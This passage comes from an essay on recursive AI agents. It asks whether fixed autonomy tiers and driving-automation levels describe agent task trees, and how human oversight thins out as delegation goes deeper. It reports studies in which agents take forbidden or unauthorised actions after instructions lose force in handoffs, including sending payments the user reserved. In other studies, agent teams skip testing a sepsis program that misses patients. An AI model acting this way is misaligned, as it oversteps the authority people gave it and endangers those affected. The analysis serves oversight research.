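The DeepDive results are harder to interpret. On the tasks that only the recursive agent solved, the average greatest depth was 4, the same as the limit, so practically every tree reached the limit. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent spends more effort on harder tasks, and they may be right. But those trees might have gone deeper with a higher limit, or the agent might keep delegating until it has to stop, so the result doesn't establish a natural depth for web research. It also rests on few cases, since the whole test had 50 questions.

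Recursion may bring no lasting advantage on short, easy tasks. When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to find one relevant email in a user's inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### Time, steps and tokens

Delegation always took more steps in these experiments, but not always more time. The figures below cover only tasks that both agents solved (for OOLONG-Real, tasks on which both scored above zero).

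| Test | Agent | Steps | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | single | 252 | 180 seconds | 8.6 million |
| | recursive | 694 | 73 seconds | 1.2 million |
| OOLONG-Real | single | 7.1 | 13 seconds | 15,100 |
| | recursive | 61.5 | 175 seconds | 324,800 |
| DeepDive | single | 5.2 | 13 seconds | 19,900 |
| | recursive | 121.2 | 233 seconds | 561,400 |

In the crafting game, 84% of delegations ran in parallel, because several agents can work on separate ingredients at once. In DeepDive, only 1.6% did, because each search depended on an earlier answer. The recursive agent was 2.5 times as fast on hard crafting tasks but about 18 times slower on web research.

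Agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves use fewer tokens on hard crafting tasks because each copy starts with a fresh context. A single agent has to reread its growing history at every step, so the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Splitting the work into short histories avoids this growth. Caching makes rereading cheaper in practice, which would narrow the difference in cost.

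The single agent was faster on OOLONG-Real because it had learned to search the transcript for patterns instead of reading it, and it often got the answer wrong. The recursive agent took 160 seconds longer but read the text, so comparing their times alone is unfair. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

### Depth that comes from the way of splitting

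A newer experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of suggesting recursion. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, chained four long-text tasks so that the agent had to solve each one to unlock the next. They used RLM-27B, a model they had trained to solve such tasks one at a time, and set no limit on recursion depth.

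Without a hint or extra training, the model worked through all four tasks in the root agent and completed 55.2% of the chains. Hinting that it should solve one task and pass the rest to a subagent lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while training it on artificial examples of that strategy raised the rate to 77.5%. Because the hint and the training encouraged the same kind of tree, this is some of the clearest evidence that recursion can hurt or help depending on whether the model has been trained to use it.

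Training in recursion wasn't enough by itself, though, because a model gains little by delegating a task to a copy that can't do it either. The model that RLM-27B was made from solved only 57.7% of the individual tasks, compared with 97.5% for RLM-27B. The same training in recursion reduced the weaker model's share of completed chains from 19.3% to 9.9%.

The successful trees in this experiment had depth 3:

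- Solve task 1, then delegate the rest (depth 0)
  - Solve task 2, then delegate the rest (depth 1)
    - Solve task 3, then delegate the rest (depth 2)
      - Solve task 4 (depth 3)

A chain of ten tasks would give depth 9 in the same way. The root could instead start one subagent for each task, one after another, passing along whatever the next one needed. Each task would still get a fresh context, and the tree would have depth 1 however long the chain was. The experiment didn't include this arrangement, so it doesn't show whether the depth itself helped or only the fresh contexts did. Similarly, the HTN method that repeats a single action *p* produces a deep tree, but a loop would do the same job.

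This may be why Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab use a depth limit of 1 in their other experiments and call it just as expressive as a higher one. The root's program can keep a list of unfinished subtasks and make a call for each. In principle, it could also handle a nested task by adding new subtasks to the list as they came up. But the root would then have to manage every part of the job, which delegation was supposed to avoid.

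### Are three depths enough in practice?

A three-tier model could seem adequate in practice if useful trees of agents nearly always stop at depth 2, even though HTN theory allows deeper ones. Some evidence supports this. Codex stops at depth 1 by default, RLMs are usually set to depth 1, and successful agents on OOLONG-Real seldom went deeper even when they could. Long texts are a common reason to delegate, and they often need to be split only once. A loop could also flatten a deeper tree that is just a chain.

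However, the default limits in products show how much delegation a company is prepared to allow, and are poor evidence for a natural limit on how deep the work goes. Anthropic changed its default from five levels of nesting to none to three within about six months, and it seems unlikely that the structure of programming tasks changed twice in that time. OpenAI's stated reasons for a low limit are cost and predictability.

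Wang's results don't establish a natural limit either, because the differences on OOLONG are so small and neither model was specially trained in recursive delegation. GPT-5 kept improving on OOLONG-Pairs as the depth limit rose to 3, and RAO's agents reached depth 10 when the recipes required it. The evidence better supports the view that depth depends on the task's structure and the agent's training, up to whatever limit is set. The evidence for very deep trees still comes mostly from one artificial game and one small model. A record of how deep subagents go in ordinary programming or research, with a limit too high to constrain them, would be more convincing than any of these tests.

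Even with a firm depth limit of 2, the three resulting depths would not be three tiers of control, because agents at different depths can do the same kind of work. In the payment example, the reviewer at depth 1 and the verifiers at depth 2 all read code and run tests. In the crafting game, agents at every depth choose recipes, combine ingredients and decide whether to delegate.

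## Whether three tiers can be laid over a recursive tree

A rule for assigning the tasks in a tree to three tiers has to sort them by the kind of control they involve. It must also keep the meanings the tier names have in driving, and never put a strategic task inside an operational one. A good test is a tree more than three levels deep in which the same task appears at several depths.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its web service off an old database library, the code through which the service stores and retrieves data. The user adds that the agent must run the whole test suite after changing any query (a request to the database). The agent's tree might look like this, with invented times in minutes:

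- Move the service to a new database library (depth 0; 106)
  - Run the test suite, to record what passes before the change (depth 1; 20)
  - Choose the new library (depth 1; 5)
  - Convert the code (depth 1; 79)
    - Convert the accounts module (depth 2; 51)
      - Rewrite its queries (depth 3; 8)
      - Run the test suite (depth 3; 20)
      - Repair the login page, which now fails a test (depth 3; 23)
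        - Correct the faulty query (depth 4; 3)
        - Run the test suite (depth 4; 20)
    - Convert the orders module (depth 2; 28)
      - Rewrite its queries (depth 3; 8)
      - Run the test suite (depth 3; 20)
  - Remove the old library (depth 1; 2)

The test suite runs four times, at depths 1, 3 and 4, with the same command each time. Choosing the library takes five minutes and affects nearly everything that follows, so it is the closest thing in the tree to choosing a route. Deciding how to repair the login page is a bit like planning a manoeuvre. Nothing in the tree closely resembles the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane, so the operational tier is hard to fill.

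### Depth from the top

The simplest rule labels depth 0 strategic, depth 1 tactical and everything deeper operational. Anyone can apply it without understanding the tasks, and no subtask gets a higher tier than its parent. But it labels the test suite tactical where it appears at depth 1 and operational where it appears at depths 3 and 4.

That result has some merit. A driver's glance in the mirror seems to belong to the tier of the decision it serves, and the test runs serve different decisions too. The run at depth 1 gives the agent a baseline for the whole migration, while the run at depth 4 checks one query. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open coding agents, lists several uses of testing, including checks after an edit, conditions for retrying, and scores that guide a search among possible changes.

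A task's depth doesn't reliably indicate its purpose, though. Both test runs in the accounts module check edits to that module, and their depths differ only because the agent made the repair a separate subtask. If the company later makes the migration part of a larger job, such as updating all its services, every task moves down one level. Choosing the library then changes from tactical to operational, although the choice itself is the same.

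The rule fails for driving too. *A Hierarchical Task Analysis of Commercial Distribution Driving in the UK* (Bedinger, Walker and colleagues, 2015) splits a lorry driver's shift into nine subtasks. Three of the nine are "operational driving tasks", "tactical driving tasks" and "strategic driving tasks", so all three tiers are at depth 1. The terms also have different meanings than in SAE J3016. Emergency manoeuvres are tactical here, whereas J3016 counts avoiding a sudden obstacle as operational. The strategic group includes listening to the surroundings and having the right attitude.

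Numbering tiers from the top works better when designers fix the shape of the tree. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for mine dispatchers in which a "Tier 1" agent plans, delegates and combines answers, and "Tier 2" agents analyse the data. The Tier 1 agent does no analysis itself, so each tier number matches a kind of work. The numbers would stop matching if Tier 2 agents also began to plan and delegate.

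### Root, middle and leaves

Another rule makes the root strategic, the leaves operational and everything between them tactical. Surveys of AI agents often describe trees this way. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an orchestrator at the root, managers below it and workers below them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes high-level, mid-level and leaf agents.

The rule applies to any tree of depth 2 or more, and it places all four test runs in the operational tier. However, choosing the library is also a leaf, so it goes in the same tier as running a command. The middle tier holds everything else, from converting all the code to repairing one page. In a tree of depth 10, it would cover nine depths.

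The experiments with ADaPT showed that whether a task is a leaf also depends on the agent. In *ReAcTree* (2025), an agent working on a subgoal can act directly or add further subgoals beneath itself, so a leaf can become a middle node during the work. In *ROMA* (2026), a component called the Atomizer decides whether to split each task, independently of the task's type.

In the migration, a stronger agent could convert the accounts module in one attempt, which would make the conversion operational. A more cautious agent could split the first test run into database tests and web page tests, which would make that run tactical. The rule classifies a task by whether the agent split it, which is weak evidence of the kind of control involved.

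### Duration

Suppose tasks that take more than an hour are strategic, those that take ten minutes to an hour are tactical, and shorter ones are operational. The results are quite sensible at first. The migration and the conversion of the code are strategic, the two modules and the repair are tactical, and rewriting queries is operational. No subtask gets a higher tier than a parent that has to wait for it, because the parent lasts at least as long. All four test runs get the same tier.

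The rule, however, makes running the tests tactical and choosing the library operational. If a computer ran the tests three times as fast, they would become operational too, so the tier depends partly on hardware. Driving has a similar problem because Hollnagel and colleagues assign a shorter duration to setting a destination than to the monitoring it guides.

Ranking tasks by how long their results last helped in that case, and it would make choosing the library strategic. But the corrected query may stay in the service as long as the library, which would make a three-minute fix strategic too. The test runs would also fall into different tiers again, because the baseline is useful until the migration ends, while a later result is out of date after the next edit.

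### Who chose the goal

SAE International leaves strategic decisions out of the dynamic driving task because the user makes them. A similar rule for agents would count a task as strategic if the user chose it, and as tactical or operational if the agent did. This would help someone who wants to know what the agent decided for itself, and it allows for users who sometimes care about details.

The rule has only two categories, so separating tactical from operational tasks would require another rule. It also breaks the order of the tiers by placing strategic tasks inside non-strategic ones. The user asked for a test run after every change to a query, so the runs at depths 3 and 4 are strategic, but they sit inside the conversion of a module and the repair of the login page, which were the agent's idea. The baseline run matters to the whole migration, yet it is the only test run that isn't strategic,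 because it was also the agent's idea.

When agents delegate, "user" becomes ambiguous as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role their user plays, allows an agent's user to be another agent. If the main agent hands the accounts module to a subagent, the main agent is the subagent's user, and it, not the company, chose that goal. Counting only human users removes the ambiguity but leaves the other two problems.

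### Position relative to parent and children

If the tiers are relative, every task has its own three. Its parent's goal is strategic, the task itself is tactical, and its subtasks are operational. When the task is repairing the login page, the strategic goal is converting the accounts module, and the operational work is correcting the query and running the tests.

Three tiers can be laid over the interior of a tree of any depth, and doing so helps show what a subagent needs to be told. A subagent that knows only that the login page is broken might repair it by bringing back the old library. It needs to know the purpose as well as the task, but it can often work out the remaining steps itself.

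But a task's relative tier depends on which task it is compared with. The repair is operational relative to the accounts module, tactical relative to itself, and strategic relative to the query. The root has no parent and the leaves have no subtasks, so those tasks have only two of the three tiers. There are three tiers only because the comparison extends one split up and one split down. Extending it two splits each way would give five.

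| Rule | Test run at depth 1 | Test runs at depth 3 | Test run at depth 4 | Choosing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth from the top | tactical | operational | operational | tactical |
| Root, middle and leaves | operational | operational | operational | operational |
| Duration | tactical | tactical | tactical | operational |
| Who chose the goal | not strategic | strategic | strategic | not strategic |
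| Relative position | depends on the viewpoint | depends on the viewpoint | depends on the viewpoint | depends on the viewpoint |

Choosing the library is the decision most like choosing a route, but it is not strategic under any of the four rules that give a fixed answer.

### Two arguments against a strict order

Some of these failures might be due to clumsy rules, but the two arguments below apply to any rule that puts every subtask in a lower tier than its parent. Both are reasoned from the definitions and have no published source.

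The *chain argument* has three premises:

1. There are exactly three tiers, in a fixed order.
2. Every subtask is in a lower tier than its parent.
3. Some branch of the tree contains more than three tasks, each a subtask of the one before.

These cannot all be true, because each step down the branch requires another tier. In the migration, one branch runs from moving the service to converting the code, converting the accounts module, repairing the login page and running the tests, so it would need five tiers. In general, a tree of depth *d* needs at least *d* + 1 tiers.

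Adding tiers would solve the problem for any one tree. It wouldn't help against the *recursion argument*, which has different premises:

1. A task's tier depends only on what kind of task it is.
2. Every subtask is in a lower tier than its parent.
3. A task of some kind can have a subtask of the same kind.

Repairing a page is a task like this. If the corrected login query had broken the checkout page, the agent could have added a second repair inside the first. Repairs would then have to be in a tier below their own, which is impossible however many tiers there are.

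For a planner with written methods, a program can check in advance whether a strict order is possible. Alford and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for a slightly looser ranking, in which a method that replaces a task with a single other task may keep the same rank, but any other method must produce only tasks of lower rank. The test fails if a task can lead back to itself by a route that includes a method with more than one subtask. When it succeeds, the number of ranks depends on the methods and need not be three.

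We should probably drop the premise that every subtask must be in a lower tier than its parent task, since it isn't true even of driving. SAE's examples of tactical work include both overtaking and changing lanes, and a driver usually has to change lanes to overtake.

### Letting tiers repeat

Under a weaker requirement, a subtask may share its parent's tier but may not have a higher one. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) proposes a rule of this form for assigning tasks to agents. It treats the task hierarchy and the ranking of agents by capability as separate structures, and requires the agent that handles a task to be at least as capable as the agents that handle any task beneath it.

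Neither argument holds here, because any number of tasks on a branch can share a tier. But now too many ways of dividing the tree into tiers meet the requirement, including putting the whole tree in one tier.

Suppose that all three tiers have to be used and that the boundaries fall at the same depths on every branch. A tree with *n* depths has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbouring depths, and two of these gaps have to be boundaries. The number of ways to choose them is

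(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 2.

That gives one way for three depths, 6 for five and 36 for ten. These are the six for the migration:

| Strategic depths | Tactical depths | Operational depths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |

Converting the accounts module, at depth 2, is operational in the first row, strategic in the last and tactical in the other four. No row puts all the test runs in one tier, because depth 4 is always operational and depth 1 never is, since the strategic and tactical tiers each need at least one depth above the operational tier. Drawing the boundaries at different depths on different branches could put the test runs in one tier, but there would be even more ways to draw them, and choosing between them would require a criterion other than depth.

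A coarse grouping can still be useful without being unique. A manager who wants a short progress report may be happy with three headings, and any of the six groupings might do. But reports that use different groupings are hard to compare. Two people could watch the same agent convert the same module, and one might say it does tactical work on its own while the other says it does only operational work, because they drew the boundaries differently. Anyone who uses such a grouping for comparison therefore has to state where the boundaries are and why.

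### The number of modules and the depth of the task

A better defence of tiers is that they were meant to name functions in a system, not positions in a tree. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), a planner does "strategic targeting" and an executor does "tactical action selection". The researchers fill each role with either a language model or a reinforcement learning policy, and the role stays the same whichever they use.

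Functions like these don't correspond to particular depths. In ROMA, the Atomizer decides whether to split a task, a planner splits it, an executor carries out tasks that need no splitting, and an aggregator combines the results. All four are available for every task in the tree. In the migration, the planner would work at depths 0 to 3, and the executor at depths 1, 3 and 4.

A planner and an executor can handle a tree of any depth if they also have a *stack*, a list in which the item added last comes off first. The procedure is short:

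1. Take the top task off the stack.
2. If the executor can do the task directly, it does so.
3. Otherwise, the planner splits the task and puts the subtasks on the stack, with the one to do first on top.
4. Repeat until the stack is empty.

During the migration, the stack would change like this:

| What has just happened | Tasks on the stack, from the top |
|---|---|
| The user makes the request | move the service |
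| The planner splits the migration | run the tests; choose the library; convert the code; remove the old library |
| The executor does the top two tasks, and the planner splits the conversion | accounts module; orders module; remove the old library |
| The planner splits the accounts module | rewrite the queries; run the tests; orders module; remove the old library |
| A test fails, and the planner adds a repair and splits it | correct the query; run the tests; orders module; remove the old library |

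The stack never holds more than four tasks. A tree of depth 40 might need a longer stack, but it wouldn't need a third module. The same arrangement works for the building with nested doors, since walking through seven doors leaves seven "close" tasks on the stack in the right order. The memory available for the stack limits how deep the tree can go, and for a language model that memory may be the size of its context.

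Existing agents, including ReCAP from Zhang and colleagues, work in much this way. *TaReD* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find a deadline in an email and add it to a to-do list. The agent finishes the email part, a scheduler resumes the to-do list part, and the parent task checks whether the original goal has been met.

For that last check, the stack has to keep each parent below its subtasks, so that the depth of the current task is the number of parents waiting. Systems that start a new agent for each subtask, such as Lumer and Paul's, spread the stack across the waiting agents. Gandhi and colleagues contrast their trees, which grow as the agent works, with fixed hierarchies.

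Robot builders had already separated the choice of module from the size of the task. Estlin, Volpe and colleagues worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Gat had defended three components. In *Decision-Making in a Robotic Architecture for Autonomy*, they objected that the usual three-part design restricts each part to one *granularity*, or size of activity. The planner handles the largest activities and the part below it handles smaller ones, even when planning would help with a small one.

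The CLARAty robot architecture has two layers, and each works at every granularity. In the lower layer, a command to "move" can go to a single motor, a limb, a whole robot or a team of robots. The upper layer combines planning with a faster component called the executive. Which of the two responds to a disturbance depends on how far it spreads through the plan. If a rover drifts off its path, the executive reacts when the trip can still finish at about the expected time, and the planner reacts when other activities have to be rearranged.

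An agent can therefore have three modules and a task tree of depth 10, so a statement about "three tiers" may be true only of the modules. Even the modules can be hard to count. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 coding agents combined several basic loops, such as planning then executing, or generating code then testing and repairing it, and that the agents did not fall into distinct types.

### The nearest published mapping

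Nobody appears to have published a rule that assigns every task in a recursive tree to one of the three driving tiers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts J3016's automation levels, but not the tiers, to agents. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) arranges agents in layers and writes the number of layers as a variable, *L*.

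The closest attempt comes from Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. They describe a system for work that lasts days or weeks, with seven layers that run from a single tool call, lasting seconds, to a goal that takes a week. Each layer keeps a short file that summarises the layer below. Three kinds of actor share the seven layers:

- Workers and automatic processes act on the lowest two.
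- A "judgment tier", a model session that wakes at intervals to review progress and decide what to do, acts on the middle three.
- The *principal*, the person who set the goal, acts on the top two.

Seven layers can be cut into three blocks in 15 ways, and there is a reason for this cut. In a ten-day test, the person attended only once a day, while the judgment session woke 211 times. The agent reproduced a published machine learning result, which shows that seven layers and three kinds of actor can work, but Nijkamp and colleagues didn't compare them with any other number. The layers are also time scales built into the system, so they don't show how often a worker splits its own task.

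The same system also has three "tiers" of intelligence: judgment, labour and deterministic processes (ordinary programs that need no model). These don't match the three kinds of actor. The person isn't included, and workers and processes are separate tiers although they share the lowest two layers.

A job's size does not determine its tier either. The system gives each job to the lowest tier that could plausibly do it, and the tier above reviews the result. A job that fails once is retried with feedback, and if it fails again it moves up a tier. Labour is divided into routine and strong workers, and the strong ones get jobs where a mistake would be serious. They accounted for 35 of the 438 worker sessions in the test.

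In the migration, a system like this might give the faulty query to a cheap model and move it to a better one after two failed attempts. The query would change tier while its depth and kind stayed the same. Moving tasks between models also creates a problem for the rule that a parent's agent must be at least as capable as its subtasks' agents. If one difficult bug at depth 4 needs the best model available, every task above it must use that model too, including routine ones.

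### When a three-way cut is justified

Three tiers are justified when a system has two boundaries at which time scale, information and type of control all change together. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) describes a system with one such boundary, which is a good case for two tiers. A language model with a view of the whole game picks a skill for each player at a slow rate, and trained policies carry out those skills at a much higher rate, using only what each player can observe nearby. There would be a good case for a third tier in a robot with the same design plus a motor controller that ran even faster on its own sensor readings.

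In a system like that, the depth of the plan doesn't affect the tiers. The language model could split its plan once or ten times before choosing a skill, and all the splitting would belong to the top tier. One way to check any proposed cut is to add another split near the top of the tree. If the tasks below it change tier, the cut depends on depth.

The migration has no such boundary between depths, because the same model reads the same code and uses the same tools at every depth. The company could instead divide the work into tiers by who does it. A person would have to approve the choice of library and the removal of the old one, the model would do the planning and editing, and an ordinary program would run the tests. All four test runs would then be in the same tier, and the choice of library would be in the top tier.

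These tiers need not follow the order of the tree. If the company also wanted a person to approve any query that handles passwords, the three-minute correction at depth 4 would move to the top tier, even though it is part of a repair that the model was managing. That is a reasonable way to arrange approvals, but "person", "model" and "program" would be more accurate names for the three groups than "strategic", "tactical" and "operational".

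## What an autonomy scale misses when it assumes a fixed number of tiers

A company could grade its coding agent's autonomy using the automation levels in SAE J3016 without calling any subtask strategic, tactical or operational. It would still depend on those three tiers, because the standard uses them to define the levels.

### How the driving levels use the tiers

SAE International explains the levels in J3016 using a schematic of driving as nested loops. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, which is mostly operational work. Level 2 automates all of that loop, and Levels 3 to 5 also automate the next one, which adds the tactical work.

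| Automation level | Work the system does | Who responds if the system can't continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steering or speed control | driver | limited conditions |
| 2 | steering and speed control | driver | limited conditions |
| 3 | all operational and tactical work | user, when the system asks | limited conditions |
| 4 | all operational and tactical work | system | limited conditions |
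| 5 | all operational and tactical work | system | wherever a typical driver could drive |

Each level up to Level 3 gives the system more of the driving. At Level 3 the system already does all of it, because SAE doesn't count strategic choices as part of driving. Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ only in who handles the fallback and in the *operational design domain*, the conditions a feature is designed for, such as traffic jams on motorways.

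Fallback and operating conditions make sense for any agent, but the tiers are harder to apply. "All operational and tactical work" would have to become something like "all the work on a task that a user sets". That covers both an agent that does the task in one attempt and one that splits it five times over and starts hundreds of subagents. The two would get the same grade if they had the same fallback and operating conditions.

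### SAE's rules for assigning a level

A feature's level reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do, and SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively establish that level. A Level 5 feature therefore remains Level 5 even after it encounters a road it can't handle, and the user of a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over even if they have fallen asleep. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE J3016, describes a stated level and operating domain as a promise from the developer to the public.

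The levels are also *nominal*, meaning the numbers are only names. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and SAE doesn't allow fractions such as 2.5. The levels are mutually exclusive, so each feature has exactly one. A car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking, but its user engages them one after the other.

These rules suit cars because the division of roles is stable. A driver who has to watch the road must do so however many times the car changes lanes. A recursive agent builds its task tree while it works, often with several branches running at once, and the shape of the tree affects how much a person can supervise.

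### The distance below the last human decision

Suppose a user approves an agent's first plan and then leaves it to work. If every split produces four subtasks, a tree of depth *d* contains

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^*d* = (4^(*d*+1) − 1) / 3

tasks. That is 21 tasks at depth 2 and 1,365 at depth 5. Not counting the whole task, the user has seen 4 of 20 subtasks in the first case (20%) and 4 of 1,364 in the second (0.3%). Real trees are less regular. The migration to a new database library had 13 subtasks, four of them in the first plan.

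The percentages understate how much the user approved, because the four approved subtasks contain all the others. Somebody who approves "convert the code" has in a general way approved rewriting queries. But how much the user has decided depends on the subtask's wording. "Remove the old library" leaves little open, while "convert the code" leaves open whether the agent may change how customers log in. In a tree of depth 5, agents may decide questions like that four splits below anything the user read.

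Work deep in a task tree can still be close to a human decision. For example, if a person had to approve password queries, the migration would have a human approval at depth 4. A scale modelled on J3016 would record neither the depth nor the approval. Those details aren't needed for a car, where a passenger chooses the destination and a Level 4 feature can do the rest.

### Goals that agents set for other agents

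An autonomy scale that excludes strategic choices leaves out more when it is applied to a recursive agent than when it is applied to a car. In the tree of depth 5, agents write 341 plans, one for every task that gets split. The user approves one of these plans, and agents choose the subgoals in the other 340. In the tree of depth 2, agents choose the subgoals in four plans.

An agent's choice of subgoals can count as strategic or tactical, depending on the viewpoint, but the scale does not show it in either case. The scale excludes the choice if it is strategic, and if it is tactical, includes it in the work automated from Level 3 upwards without distinguishing four plans from 340.

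These subgoals may also come from sources other than the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, points out that an agent decides its sequence of actions as it runs, partly from retrieved documents and other agents' messages, which may be untrustworthy. A subagent can then delegate further based on what it has read.

### Branches under different supervision

Molly Wang's *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the example of an agent repairing a live online service to distinguish delegating work from delegating the right to act. Most subagents diagnose the fault or draft a fix in a disposable copy of the code, but one eventually asks for permission to install its fix on the live service. Wang describes a large tree of agents working in sandboxes, where outside controls prevent the harm in question, and a smaller tree of agents with authority to do something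 irreversible.

This system is hard to grade with one automation level. A person may have to approve the installation, while nobody watches the agents in the sandboxes. Grading the system by its least supervised branch would make it sound dangerously independent, though that branch may be harmless, and grading it by its most supervised branch would suggest that a person checks everything. An average would mean little, and SAE's ban on fractional levels rules it out.

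The company could instead give each branch its own level, much as SAE grades a car's features rather than the whole car. That would be an improvement, but an agent creates branches as it works, whereas a manufacturer knows a car's features in advance. A person or program would therefore have to grade each new branch before it started work.

### Depth that changes during the work

An agent's maker can state a depth limit in the design, but that only sets the tree's maximum depth. In the migration, no plan included repairing the login page until a test failed. Under SAE's rule, an event like this wouldn't change the agent's level, just as one difficult road doesn't change a car's.

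Some systems have no fixed depth limit. *LCM* (2026) describes one in which an agent may delegate only a strictly smaller part of its own responsibility. This rule is meant to guarantee that delegation ends without fixing the number of splits in advance.

Depth can also grow for reasons unrelated to task difficulty. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 1,284 consecutive tasks from a simulated student's year. Whenever its context was nearly full, the agent handed all the remaining work to a subagent. In one run, it had done this 65 times by task 1,244. It was then at depth 65, but that depth mostly reflected how much text had built up, not 65 layers of planning.

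### Which ancestor takes over

Under J3016, either the system or a user responds when a car's automation can't continue. When a subagent at depth *d* can't continue, the subagent itself, any of the *d* agents above it, or the user could respond, which makes *d* + 2 candidates. There are two candidates at depth 0, as in a car, and seven at depth 5.

Who should fix a failure depends on which decision went wrong. If the login page fails because of a typo, the subagent can correct it. If the new library can't work with the company's login system, the mistake was the choice of library. Only the main agent or the user can choose a different one, so the agent converting the accounts module might try one repair after another.

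*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests basing the response to a failure on how reversible it is. A failure that is easy to undo can lead to an automatic handover to another agent, while a serious and irreversible one should stop the work or go to a human. The paper also notes that the agent at the top may be unable to monitor a subagent's subagent as closely as its own subagent. It may have to rely on the agent in between for a report, so the ancestor best placed to correct a mistake may never hear of it.

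Stopping safely can be difficult too. A Level 4 car can pull over and park, which SAE calls a *minimal risk condition*. But if an agent stops after converting the accounts module and before converting the orders module, it may leave the service in a worse state than if both modules used either library alone. Other branches may still be changing the code.

Making an ancestor responsible doesn't ensure that it will act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose these targets so that no program could meet both. Some programs came from a single agent and others from a manager agent with eight coding agents below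 it.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points on average. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about five for two less capable models. Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, or to fix it when they saw it was missing patients. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

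One remedy was to make the coding agents report safety concerns to the manager, who then decided what to do, but this didn't reliably help. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file, usually worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification usually worked best. The safety lead was a sibling of the other coding agents, so even the list of *d* + 2 candidates left out the agent best able to take over.

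In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combination was again the most reliable remedy, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Both experiments used only Claude models. Both teams had a depth of 1, so the problem doesn't require a deep tree.

### What ten handoffs do to an instruction

A simple calculation suggests that long chains of delegation are very unreliable. If each handoff independently preserves the user's intent 95% of the time, ten handoffs preserve it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a loss of 3% per handoff, for a total loss of 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The book presents this as a conceptual model, and the 3% is an assumption.

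Checking and retrying change the result considerably. Suppose a check notices 80% of faulty handoffs, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry with the same 95% chance of success. Each handoff then works with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and ten in a row work about 89% of the time. This assumes that the checker knows what the user originally wanted. An agent that compares its subagent's instructions only with its own will miss any error that was already there.

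The assumption that each handoff loses the same amount of information is also doubtful. In the student simulation, Li and colleagues compared giving each new agent the complete record with relying on each agent to copy out its instructions for the next. On an exam question about a lecture from 291 tasks earlier, agents with the complete record succeeded in five of six runs. Agents that relied on copying failed in all twelve, and after several handoffs they had lost or garbled the instruction to search for old lectures. If an instruction had a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, it would have less than a 4% chance of surviving 65, so how agents pass on information can matter far more than how often they do it.

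A handoff can also mention a requirement without conveying that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied workplace tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly found a reason to stop. In one example, a company wants to send a document before a deadline, but a required security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

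When the handoff stated the requirement directly, the next agent never took a forbidden action. When the handoff went through several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of the requirements lost their binding force, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to deal with weakened fewer requirements (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%), so the share of requirements weakened is a poor predictor of how often the next agent takes a forbidden action.

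Sun and colleagues replayed 64 damaged handoffs and found a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full requirement reduced that rate to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were still damaged. The agents had to treat the handoff as authoritative and couldn't look up the full policy, so these rates probably overstate the problem for products with better access to the original request. The results also show that multiplying 95% rates together leaves out the effect of a late check, which can recover an instruction that earlier agents had nearly lost.

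Other studies have found problems with a single handoff. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found that delegating searches did not consistently improve accuracy. For questions about events after the main model's training, delegation could produce much worse answers than letting the same model search directly. Distorted queries were a recurring cause. In simulated company workflows, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that common failures included requests with missing information and tasks that agents delegated too early or never delegated.

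### Permissions in deeper trees

The best evidence on depth comes from *MasDrift* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions. In one, the agents may check supplier payments and prepare them for approval but must not send any money, although they have the tools to do so. Nobody attacks or misleads the agents, so any unauthorised action results from their ordinary efforts to finish the job.

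The researchers arranged agents in trees with one, two or three layers of supervisors above the workers, so the workers were at depth 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one unauthorised action.

| Depth of the workers | Average of five models | GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano workers |
|---|---|---|---|
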